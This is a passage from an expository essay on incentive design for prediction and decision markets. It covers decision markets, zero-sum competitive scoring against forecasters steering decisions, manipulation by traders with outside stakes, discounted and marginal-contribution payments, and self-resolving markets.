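Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by making a separate forecast for each possible response. For example, they can estimate the probability of an outbreak if officials intervene and the probability if officials don't. If the forecast affects the outbreak only through the officials' decision, publishing it doesn't change either probability. But it can change what the officials decide, and therefore which of the two forecasts anyone can check.

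Decision markets, which Hanson proposed in 1999, have this problem. In a decision market, the decision maker runs one prediction market for each option, takes the option that looks best, and cancels the other markets. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The markets give solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to trade knows that solar's chance is only 1/3.

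If the expert corrects the solar price, the company chooses wind and cancels the solar market, so the expert earns nothing. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which is the worse investment. The expert then expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar price, on a version of the Brier score that counts both outcomes.

The expert could earn almost as much without lying about wind. Lowering the solar price from 67% to just above 40% would keep solar in the lead and earn about 0.21. The expert would reveal that solar was overpriced but withhold the part of the information that would have changed the decision.

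Othman and Sandholm first described this incentive in 2010. They proved that if the decision maker always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can make honesty optimal for a lone expert. Chen and colleagues, building on earlier work by Chen and Kash, showed that a decision market can reward honest forecasts only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The market must then divide each payment by the probability that the chosen option had of being chosen.

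Suppose the company picks the option that looks better 90% of the time and the other option 10% of the time. If the expert is honest, the company invests in solar one time in ten and pays ten times the usual amount for the correction, so the expert's expected payment is again 2/9. If the expert claims that wind has no chance, solar still contributes 2/9 on average, but the false wind forecast costs the expert 0.32. In simulations in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022), strictly proper scores for decisions let agents with different information learn to solve a repeated choice problem.

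This solution has two limits. The company must sometimes make the investment it believes is worse, and Hudson points out that people often can't commit to this when an option is bad enough. The result also covers only myopic experts, and an expert who can trade again may still gain by waiting, as in an ordinary prediction market.

Another solution is to pay the expert a share of what the decision is worth. An expert who earns a fixed fraction of the profit wants the company to choose wind, but might still misreport wind's exact chance, as long as wind came out ahead. Boeken and colleagues show how to add a bonus for accuracy. If the company knows that the options differ in expected value by more than some minimum, it can keep the bonus too small for the expert to gain by steering the company to a worse option. This method only works if the company can put a value on each outcome, which is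 easier for profits than for public health.

### Competition between forecasters who know the same things

Hudson shows that competition between forecasters can remove their incentive to steer the decision, without requiring random choices or a price for every outcome. Each forecaster gives a forecast for every option. Once an option is chosen, the forecasters are scored relative to each other on their forecasts for that option, and their scores sum to zero.

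Suppose option X succeeds with probability 0.5 and option Y with probability 0.25. A lone forecaster who is honest about both expects a Brier loss of 0.25, because the decision maker chooses X. If the forecaster instead says that X has only a 10% chance, the decision maker chooses Y and the expected loss falls to 0.1875. This lie doesn't help if the forecaster is scored relative to an honest rival. Even if the decision maker chose Y, both forecasters would get the same score, so the forecaster's relative score would be zero.

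Hudson also needs a decision rule that prevents one forecaster from hiding a good option. In the main version, the decision maker uses the most favourable forecast for each option. The decision maker therefore judges X by the rival's honest 0.5 and chooses it, and the forecaster who said 0.1 loses by 0.16. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this game, the decision maker takes the best option and all forecasts for it are honest. With two forecasters, averaging their forecasts also works, under a mild condition on the decision maker's preferences. Hudson also proves that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike and all forecasters alike, only these zero-sum rules can achieve this.

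The relative score alone would not prevent steering if each forecaster made only one forecast. In the opening example, suppose the public reacts only to forecaster A, and rival B reports 0.5. If A publishes 1, the probability rises to 0.8. A then expects a loss of 0.20 and B a loss of 0.25, so A gains a lead by steering the outcome. Separate forecasts for each option prevent this because A can't make B's honest forecasts wrong.

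Hudson tested the method by training small neural networks in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, deliberately rewarding them for influencing the decision. Without competition, the networks became very accurate about the actions the decision maker chose but less accurate across all actions, and the decision maker stopped benefiting from further training. Networks trained on a zero-sum score became more accurate overall, and the decision maker's results kept improving. In another test, the zero-sum score reduced steering in networks that had already learned to steer. The simulation shows that networks can learn to steer when training includes the effect of their forecasts, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce this behaviour.

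### When one forecaster knows more

Hudson's proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probability of every outcome under every option. But a relative score discourages forecasters from sharing the evidence that would give them all this knowledge. In the earlier example, a forecaster lost a lead of 0.09 by sharing.

Steering can return when forecasters know different things. For example, forecasters A and B both know that wind has a 50% chance of making a profit. A also has evidence that solar's chance is 30%. B hasn't seen that evidence and thinks it was equally likely to show 30% or 90%, so B believes solar's chance is 60%. The company averages the two forecasts for each option and chooses the option with the higher average. Each forecaster earns the other's Brier loss minus their own.

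| What A tells B | A's solar forecast | B's solar forecast | Company's choice | A's expected lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 0.60 | Wind | 0 |
| Nothing | 0.41 | 0.60 | Solar | 0.078 |
| Everything | 0.30 | 0.30 | Wind | 0 |
| Everything | 0.71 | 0.30 | Solar | −0.168 |

If A is honest, the company chooses wind. A knows no more about wind than B does, so A has no lead. A can get the company to choose solar, the option on which B is badly wrong, by overstating its chance. A forecaster with better information about one option therefore wants the company to take that option, even if it is worse. If B expects A to do this, B may also misreport, understating solar's chance to avoid a loss.

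Using the most favourable forecast for each option doesn't solve the problem either. If both forecasters are honest, the company uses B's 60% for solar, ignores A's better-informed 30%, and chooses solar over wind.

Once A has told B everything, A loses 0.168 by steering the company towards solar, instead of gaining 0.078. Sharing would therefore restore Hudson's result, but A scores higher by withholding the evidence. The relative score removes the gain from steering only when forecasters have the same information, and it gives them a reason not to share what they know.

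Hudson leaves the case where forecasters have different information as an open question for theory. One version of the simulations, which worked well, took both forecasts from the same network with different parts randomly switched off. But those forecasts differed because of random noise, not because one network had evidence that it could share or withhold. Two copies of a model with identical information would satisfy the assumption, at least until they started to collect evidence separately.

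The company can solve both problems if it is willing to choose at random. It can pay each forecaster an absolute score divided by the probability that the company would choose the option it did, as in the method of Chen and colleagues. A's expected payment then depends only on A's own forecasts, not on what B says or how likely the company is to choose each option. A can't gain by steering the decision and loses nothing by telling B about solar, even though they started with different information. But A earns nothing extra for telling B, so A might stay silent if writing up the evidence takes even a little effort.

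Boeken and colleagues' error estimate also avoids comparing forecasters, so it doesn't penalize sharing. But their proof assumes that the forecaster knows the true probabilities. Suppose a forecaster knows that wind's chance is 50%, but thinks solar's is equally likely to be 30% or 90%. The expected squared error is zero for wind and 0.09 for solar, so the forecaster would steer the company towards wind. Although the forecaster no longer has a reason to favour predictable outcomes, it would still favour the options it understands best.

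If A and B each get a share of the company's profit instead, both want the company to have all the relevant evidence, because their pay depends on how good the decision is rather than on knowing more than a rival.

### Traders with a stake in the price

In all these examples, forecasters care only about their scores. In *Market manipulation with outside incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2014) study traders who also profit from the forecast itself. For example, a health agency might use a prediction market on flu to decide how much vaccine to buy. A vaccine company trading in this market would benefit from a high final price, whatever happens with the flu.

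In the model, Alice trades first, Bob trades second, and the market then closes. Each has a private signal. Only Alice has an outside stake in the final price, and both know about it. Because each trades only once, neither has the usual reason to wait.

In one numerical example, the market uses the logarithmic rule with natural logs, and Alice's outside profit is equal to the final price. If she has a strong signal, she believes that the probability of widespread flu is 64%, and if she has a weak one, 54%. Bob's signal will then move the final price to one of these values:

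| | Bob's signal is strong | Bob's signal is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's signal is strong | 100% | 10% |
| Alice's signal is weak | 90% | 0% |

Convincing Bob that her signal is strong therefore earns Alice an extra 0.1. If Bob trusted a price of 64%, Alice could set that price even with a weak signal, at an expected trading cost of only 0.021, so honest trading can't be an equilibrium.

Bob can still learn Alice's signal if she trades at a more extreme price. If her signal were weak, she would raise the price to at most about 75% to be believed, because beyond that her expected trading loss would exceed 0.1. If her signal is strong, she can therefore prove it by moving the price to 75%. She expects to lose only 0.028 by doing this, since she believes that flu is more likely. Bob then works out her signal, and the final price reflects all the information. Chen and colleagues prove that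 such an equilibrium exists exactly when the highest price Alice would accept with a strong signal is at least as high as the highest she would accept with a weak one. Here, those prices are about 83% and 75%, so the equilibrium exists.

Alice exaggerates her price, but Bob knows how to interpret it, so no information is lost. In other equilibria, Alice sets the same price whichever signal she receives, because Bob wouldn't believe her anyway. Some or all of her information then stays private, even though she might prefer to reveal it.

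The good equilibrium depends on the scoring rule and the order of trading. The logarithmic rule helps because its penalties have no upper limit. In a Brier market with the same signals, an Alice with a weak signal who reported 100% would expect to lose only 0.46² ≈ 0.21. If convincing Bob were worth more than that to her, Bob could not infer from any price that her signal was strong. Bob also has to trade last. If Alice could trade after him, she would raise a correct price of 10% to about 32%, stopping there because a further increase would lose her more than it gained.

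Above all, Bob has to know about Alice's stake. Suppose he knows only that she might have one. Alice would honestly set the price at 64% if she had a strong signal and no stake, so if she had a weak signal and a stake, she could mislead Bob by setting the same price. Chen and colleagues prove that if the stake is large enough to make this worthwhile, no equilibrium reveals all the information, however small the chance that Alice has a stake. Publishing traders' conflicts of interest can therefore help the market price reflect what they know, even if they keep those interests.

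People sometimes try to move prices for outside reasons. Chen and colleagues cite a party that emailed its members before the 1999 Berlin state election, encouraging them to buy its contracts in order to influence voters. This moved the price temporarily. In a laboratory market run by Hanson and others, half of the participants in one condition earned more if prices were high. They tried to raise prices, but the other traders counteracted this, and prices stayed as accurate as they were without manipulators. Everyone knew that some participants were manipulators, but not which ones. We can't tell from the accuracy of these prices how much information each manipulator revealed.

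Monroe and Waggoner (2024), in *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions*, design a process for groups whose members both make forecasts and care about the decision. Members first forecast each project's effects on outsiders, with penalties for misreporting that are large compared with any one member's stake. Members then vote by a method that gives every project some chance of being chosen. As in the decision markets above, the process divides the forecasting rewards for a project by its chance of being chosen, so members can't raise their expected rewards by voting for projects they know more about. Monroe and Waggoner prove that the forecasts come arbitrarily close to honest ones as the forecasting rewards grow. They also prove that, with two projects, the result approaches the best possible one as the total benefits grow relative to the largest individual stake. This second guarantee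 is much weaker if one member stands to gain a large part of the total.

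## Which reward designs make early disclosure pay?

The simplest way to discourage waiting is to pay less for later trades. In the discounted market scoring rule of Chen and colleagues, traders change the forecast as usual, but the market multiplies the first trade's gain or loss by 1, the second's by d, the third's by d², and so on, where d is between 0 and 1.

In the earlier game, the event happens only if Alice's and Bob's bits are both 1. Without a discount, Alice earns 0.311 on average by trading honestly at once and 0.5 by waiting until Bob has traded. With the discount, waiting earns 0.5d², so trading honestly at once earns more when d is below about 0.79 (the square root of 0.311/0.5).

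This threshold compares only immediate honesty with complete silence, but Alice can also bluff. If Bob trusted her completely, a bluff could earn her an unlimited payment even with the discount, because any fraction of an unlimited amount is unlimited. No discount can therefore make complete honesty an equilibrium in this game.

A discount makes bluffing rarer. In the earlier restricted version of the game, Alice bluffs one time in three when she has a 0. If her second trade counts only half as much, she bluffs one time in 15, by the same calculation. A bluff earns her one bit less than honesty on the first trade, so Bob's mistake now has to be twice as valuable to her as before. Bob will only make such a large mistake if he is almost sure she is honest.

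### How fast does a discounted market learn?

Chen and colleagues prove that when two traders with independent signals take turns, the price converges to the pooled forecast in every equilibrium, although bluffing may continue. The two-bit game illustrates the proof. Suppose payments halve after each pair of trades, and let D be the profit still available, before discounting, after Alice and Bob have each traded once.

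The first two trades pay out 0.811 − D, and all later trades together pay at most D/2. Alice must expect at least 0.311 in total, since she could get that by trading honestly at once. Bob must expect at least 0.311 too, because his signal is worth no less after Alice's move than before it. Hence

0.811 − D + D/2 ≥ 0.622, so D ≤ 0.378.

So in any equilibrium, the first two trades close, on average, more than half of the gap between the opening price and the pooled forecast. The remaining trades form another game with independent signals, so the same argument applies again and the gap shrinks exponentially.

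The speed depends on the discount and on how complementary the signals are. Chen and colleagues measure complementarity by dividing the sum of the signals' separate values by their combined value, which gives 0.622/0.811 = 0.77 here. The theorem excludes games where this ratio is zero, such as the earlier one where the event happens if two coins land differently. An honest first trade earns nothing in that game, so shrinking the later payments gives nobody a reason to make one.

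Discounting later trades weakens the incentive to report late news. With d = 0.79, the twentieth trade pays about 1% of the normal amount, so a trader who learns something important at that point has little reason to report it and even less reason to look for it. The discount is also unnecessary when signals are conditionally independent, since traders then report honestly and immediately without it.

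Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Axelrod and others in which a form of discounting led people to trade earlier. The experiment used a parimutuel market, where winners share the losers' stakes, so it provides some evidence that people respond to discounts but doesn't test this particular rule.

### Discounting forecasts instead of trades

Ban objects that this discount reduces bluffing without preventing it, and proposes a different one. Each forecast gets a weight k that depends on when the forecaster made it, and later forecasts get smaller weights. Someone who replaces an old forecast with a new one earns

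k(new) × S(new forecast) − k(old) × S(old forecast).

The payments still telescope, which Ban's general proof needs.

If Alice misreports at first, she lowers her own first score, but she also lowers the score of Bob's reply, which she later replaces at a profit. Honesty is her best response to an honest Bob if her first forecast has enough weight relative to his reply. In the two-bit game with the Brier score, suppose Alice has a 0 and reports r instead of 0. Her expected loss rises by r². Half the time Bob has a 1 and replies with 2r, which has a loss of 4r², so his expected loss rises by 2r², twice as much as hers. The ratio is also two if she has a 1. Prompt honesty is therefore a best response if her first forecast has at least twice the weight of Bob's reply, and strictly best if it has more than twice.

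The logarithmic rule has no such threshold in this game, because a reply of 100% can cost an unlimited amount. The choice of scoring rule thus matters even after the patron has decided to discount. (In a game this short, the discount of Chen and colleagues leads to the same comparison, so the Brier score would help there too.)

Ban also works out the required discount for numerical estimates with normally distributed errors. For two equally accurate forecasters with no other information, scored by the logarithmic rule, no discount is needed if the correlation between their errors is −0.5 or higher. At −0.8, the first forecast needs at least 2.5 times the weight of the reply, and at −0.9, at least five times. At −1, no discount is steep enough. When one forecaster tends to err high and the other low, their information is complementary, because their average is much better than either estimate.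 Under the Brier-type rule for such estimates, prompt honesty always requires a discount.

When weights shrink, people also earn a reward for repeating the current forecast. Suppose a forecast of 50% has a weight of 1, and somebody repeats it when the weight has fallen to 0.5. Under the base-2 logarithmic rule, they earn 0.5 × (−1) − 1 × (−1) = 0.5 bits without adding any information. Ban suggests making this payment automatically, since deducting it would bring back the incentive to misreport. The patron's total expected loss still has the same upper limit as in an ordinary market.

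A bigger difficulty is that the right discount depends on how the forecasters' information relates to one another's, which the patron rarely knows. A very steep discount would be safe in theory but would leave later forecasters with trivial payments. Ban recommends basing the weights on the number of forecasts made, not on the calendar, so that the weights fall fastest just after big news, when forecasters have the most to gain from misleading others. The patron could then reset the weights at random, unannounced times.

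### Paying traders as if they had chosen the best moment

Another approach is to pay traders whatever they could have gained by waiting. Ghoneim and Williamson (2012), in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, give an example of a logarithmic market that opens at a price of 0.5. One trader believes the probability is 0.4 and the other believes it is 0.7. In natural-log units, the first expects to earn 0.020 by trading immediately, but 0.192 by waiting until the other moves the price to 0.7. The first trader learns nothing by waiting and gains only because the price is further from their belief.

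Their alternative pays each trader as though they had replaced the report with the lowest expected score in the whole market, calculated from the trader's own forecast. The trader who believes 0.4 then expects 0.192 whether they report first or last. Honest reporting remains optimal because any other report would lower the trader's own expected score and could only make the comparison less favourable.

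A fuller version also removes the gain from misleading others. Traders report both their original belief and their belief after hearing from others, and the market compares both reports only with other traders' original beliefs. Ghoneim and Williamson prove that honesty is then the best strategy even if the other traders lie.

These payments no longer cancel out from one trader to the next, so the patron's worst-case loss grows in proportion to the number of traders. Ghoneim and Williamson show that this is the smallest loss that achieves their goal. With the logarithmic rule, the loss is also unlimited unless the market forbids extreme reports. The extra money attracts people with nothing to contribute. In the example above, a newcomer who copied the forecast of 0.7 would expect to earn 0.184.

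The proof also assumes that a trader can't learn more by reporting later. That assumption removes the main reason for waiting in the two-bit game, where Alice waits to combine Bob's bit with her own. The design therefore stops traders from waiting until the price is less accurate so they can correct it, but it doesn't stop them from waiting for better information.

Ban describes a cheaper rule that addresses only bluffing. It pays each forecaster the lowest of the scores from their separate forecasts. A second forecast can then only reduce the expected payment, so nobody makes a misleading first forecast with the aim of correcting it later. But forecasters still choose when to make their one forecast, and in the two-bit game both traders would like to go second. A forecaster who receives new information after reporting also has no reason to reveal it.

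### Sealed reports

If everyone submits one forecast by a deadline and the platform hides them all until then, nobody can gain by waiting to see what others forecast. Forecasters also can't learn from each other, so the platform has to combine the forecasts itself.

Averaging forecasts can go wrong in simple cases. Suppose the prior is 50% and two forecasters each see a signal that is right 80% of the time. Both signals point to yes, so each forecaster reports 80%, and a platform that averages the reports gets 80%. If the signals have independent errors, the pooled forecast should be 94%, because multiplying odds of 4 to 1 by 4 to 1 gives 16 to 1. But if both forecasters had read the same newspaper article, the right forecast would be 80%, and multiplying the odds would make it overconfident. In an open market, the second forecaster might recognise the source of the first forecast and leave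 the price alone.

*Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu, 2021) adds a payment rule to a sealed design. Forecasters report how strongly their evidence supports each outcome, and the platform multiplies the odds to form a combined forecast. It then pays each person as though they had reported last. The payment is their marginal contribution, which is the combined forecast's score minus its score without their report.

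The main concern is that ordinary markets can also make people hurry too much. For example, "courtsiders" attend tennis matches and send the results to bettors a few seconds before the broadcast. They can profit from this even though the public would have had the same information moments later.

Such a race can be very wasteful. Suppose three people can each spend an amount c, up to one-third, to learn the answer with probability 3c. Knowing the answer is worth 1 to society, and the market pays 1 to whoever reports it first, with ties broken at random. In the symmetric equilibrium, each spends one-third and learns the answer for certain, so together they spend as much as the answer is worth. If each spent about 0.14, at least one would still learn the answer about 81% of the time, and the expected net benefit would be about 0.38.

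Paying for marginal contributions leads people to put in less effort, because a person earns something only if nobody else found the answer, which is the only case in which their work was useful. Schoenebeck and colleagues prove more generally that this rule has an equilibrium in which everyone reports honestly and puts in the best amount of effort achievable when all follow the same strategy. The patron doesn't have to know how costly or accurate the information is. The proof requires diminishing returns to effort and equally good signals that are independent given the outcome.

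### Paying for every day that information was useful

A sealed market doesn't help someone who needs a forecast before its deadline. Schoenebeck and colleagues therefore propose a second design, in which people can report whenever they like, but only once each. The platform keeps two running forecasts for each person, one with their report and one without it. It pays them the difference between the two forecasts' scores, added up over time, with more weight on periods when the information matters more.

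Under this rule, a late report loses the payment for the time when it could have improved the forecast. This matters in markets that use the Brier score, even when signals are conditionally independent. Suppose an event has a 2% prior probability and each signal is right 80% of the time. The first four reports reduce the expected Brier loss by 0.0008, 0.0021, 0.0031 and 0.0026, so in an ordinary Brier market, a forecaster who expected to be first would rather be third. With payment over time, a report starts to earn money as soon as it arrives, whatever its position, so reporting at once is best.

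The same payments could help with the two-bit game if the platform knew how to combine the bits. Suppose the market runs for ten days and Bob reports after five. If Alice reports on the first day, she earns 0.311 for the first five days and 0.5 for the last five, an average of 0.41. If she waits for Bob, she earns 0.5 for only the last five days, an average of 0.25. But the theorem doesn't cover this case, because the design combines reports by multiplying odds, which is correct only when signals are conditionally independent.

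Complementary information would also make this rule expensive. If both traders revealed their bits at once, each would earn 0.5, because either bit alone is worth much less than the two together. The patron would therefore pay 1 for information worth 0.811. For the two overlapping signals about a coin toss from the earlier section, the patron would pay only about 0.36 for information worth 0.46.

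### Sharing the reward

The patron can instead pay everyone for the quality of the group's final forecast. In the two-bit game, Alice and Bob would each receive the total improvement, which is 0.811 on average. Alice has no reason to mislead Bob, because a worse final forecast would reduce her own pay. Ban proves that this design leads to honest forecasts and full disclosure, but the design doesn't reward early disclosure, because only the final forecast counts. The patron could fix that by paying for the group's average score over time, so that everyone earns less the longer useful information stays private.

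The patron also pays every participant for the full improvement, including people who know nothing. Ban points out that refusing to pay those who repeat the current forecast would make matters worse, because they would change it slightly to look informed.

Splitting one payment among the participants limits the cost but weakens the incentive to work. Suppose Bob has already found his bit, and Alice's would cost her 0.3 to find. Her bit would add 0.5 to the value of the forecast, so the work is worth doing. But if she gets half of the improvement, finding the bit adds only 0.25 to her pay, and she does better not to look for it. With ten people sharing equally, it would add only 0.05.

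Full payment avoids this dilution, but people may still wait for others to obtain signals. In the coin-toss game, the first signal is worth 0.278 and the second adds 0.182. If a signal costs 0.2 to obtain, only one person should obtain one, and each would prefer that the other person do it.

Marginal-contribution pay gives each person the group's full reward minus what the group would have earned without that person's report. Because people can't change the subtracted amount by altering their own reports, they have the same incentive to work as under full group pay, but those who add nothing are paid nothing. The two schemes create different incentives, however, when people share evidence outside the official reports.

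### Does the design reward explanations?

Sempere and Lawsen found that people who explain their forecasts on forecasting platforms help their rivals. Marginal-contribution pay doesn't solve this. If Alice explains her evidence to Bob before he reports, and he includes it in his forecast, then removing her report from the platform's calculation may change nothing, in which case she would earn nothing for information that only she had found. To credit her properly, the platform would need to know what Bob would have forecast without her explanation. Group pay doesn't require this, because Alice benefits from a better forecast whoever makes it.

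A platform might want to keep relative scores and add a group bonus, but a small bonus isn't enough. Suppose a forecaster's pay is the crowd's average Brier loss minus their own, minus w times the crowd's average loss. The terms combine to

(1 − w) × crowd's loss − own loss.

If w is below 1, a forecaster gains when the crowd does worse, so publishing evidence still costs them money. If w is exactly 1, the crowd's loss drops out and the pay becomes an absolute score. Publishing evidence earns a reward only if w is above 1, but then the forecaster no longer gains from being more accurate than the crowd. Setting w above 1 also rules out zero-sum scores such as Hudson's, which can stop equally informed forecasters from steering decisions.

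Prizes for comments, or a flat bonus for each piece of information shared, avoid this conflict by paying for explanations separately. In the experiment by Yadav and colleagues, such a bonus nearly tripled the number of tasks that o3 agents completed, but the system could track exactly which useful pieces an agent had sent. On an open forum, a flat bonus would also pay for comments that help nobody, and a forecaster with very valuable evidence might still earn more by keeping quiet.

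### Questions whose answers nobody can check

All the designs so far need an outcome to score forecasts against. Some questions, such as how much a policy reduced crime, never get one, and others resolve too late to be useful. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes using the market's final forecast instead.

In one design, people take turns making one forecast each, and the market closes with a small fixed probability after each forecast, so nobody knows in advance when it will end. The last few people get a flat fee, and everyone else is paid according to how much closer they moved the forecast to the final one. If the final forecast is 70%, for example, a person earns 70% of what the logarithmic market scoring rule would pay if the event had happened, plus 30% of what it would pay if it hadn't.

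An early forecaster may mislead the person who makes the final forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues show that this becomes harder as more independent signals arrive between the two forecasts. Their formula requires 21 such signals, each right 80% of the time, to guarantee that misreporting shifts the expected final forecast by no more than one percentage point. If each signal is right 60% of the time, it requires 149.

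Honesty can become the best strategy well before that. Someone with a yes-or-no signal can lie only by claiming to have seen the opposite signal, a large lie that later evidence is likely to expose. By the formula, six later signals are enough for strict honesty in both cases above. Forecasters with more finely graded information can tell smaller lies, so more people have to come after them to make honesty the best strategy.

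If the organiser wants an average of 20 scored forecasts and pays the last six forecasters a flat fee, the probability of closing after each forecast should be 1 in 26. Each forecaster then has about a 21% chance of getting the flat fee, whatever they report.

The proof for self-resolving markets assumes conditionally independent signals and a shared prior, conditions under which ordinary logarithmic markets already work well. Self-resolving markets therefore extend these results to questions without a checkable answer, but they don't fix the problem of complementary information.

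These markets also have other equilibria. Forecasters could all repeat the opening forecast, although they would then earn nothing from the scored part, or they could all swap the meanings of yes and no. Shared mistakes are a more practical concern. If all the forecasters trust the same flawed study, the final forecast will include its error, and the market will reward people for moving towards that forecast.

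### Can a better scoring rule solve the problem by itself?

Ideally, a designer would choose a scoring rule that makes any information substitutes, so that everyone hurries to report without discounts or extra subsidies. Chen and Waggoner call a mechanism for immediate disclosure "somewhat of a holy grail for prediction markets". They found, quite generally, that a designer cannot always find a suitable rule for a given set of signals.

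Changing the proper scoring rule can't always make early disclosure pay. For example, two traders might each see one of two independent fair coins and forecast whether the coins land differently. Revealing the first coin doesn't change the forecast, so under any proper scoring rule the first trader earns nothing and the trader who reveals the second coin earns the entire reward. The choice of rule affects only the size of that reward.

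In other games, a different rule can make whole signals behave like substitutes and still fail. Suppose the score in the two-bit game depends only on whether a forecast is above or below the opening price of 25%:

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Above 25% | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Exactly 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Below 25% | −0.75 | +0.25 |

This rule is proper but not strictly proper, though adding a small Brier-score term would make it strictly proper without changing the argument. The first bit is now worth 0.25 and the second 0.125, so Alice earns more by reporting honestly at once than by saying nothing.

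But she can earn still more by revealing only part of what she knows. When she has a 1, she moves the price to 50% two times out of three and to 12.5% otherwise. When she has a 0, she always moves it to 12.5%. Even if Bob knows she is doing this, his expected profit falls from 0.125 to 0.083, and she collects the difference when she trades again. Agents disclose immediately only if every part of a signal loses value as others reveal theirs, which is much harder to arrange than making the signal as a whole lose value.

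Chen and Waggoner found more positive results for designing complements, which is the opposite of what a patron in a hurry needs. They do suggest heuristics for creating substitutes in practice. When those fail, the patron has to change when people can report or whose success they get paid for, and each option has its own cost:

| Design | Behaviour it prevents or reduces | New cost |
|---|---|---|
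| Discount on each trade | Long delays, and some bluffing | Little reward for late news |
| Discount on each forecast | Delay and bluffing, if the discount is steep enough and one exists | Pay for repeating old forecasts; the patron must know roughly how the information fits together |
| Pay only the lowest score | Bluffing and correcting it later | Forecasters still wait for the best moment and don't report later news |
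| Pay as if traded at the best moment | Waiting for a worse price to correct | The subsidy grows with the number of traders, and copying pays |
| Sealed reports | Waiting for others and copying them | Forecasters can't learn from each other, so the platform must combine reports correctly |
| Marginal contribution over time | Late reports and wasteful races | High payments for complementary information, and no credit for informal explanations |
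| Group reward | Misleading or hiding evidence from other forecasters | Pay for people who add nothing, or weaker incentives to work |
| Self-resolving market | Misleading later forecasters when nobody can check the answer | Many independent forecasters, flat fees and rewards for shared mistakes |
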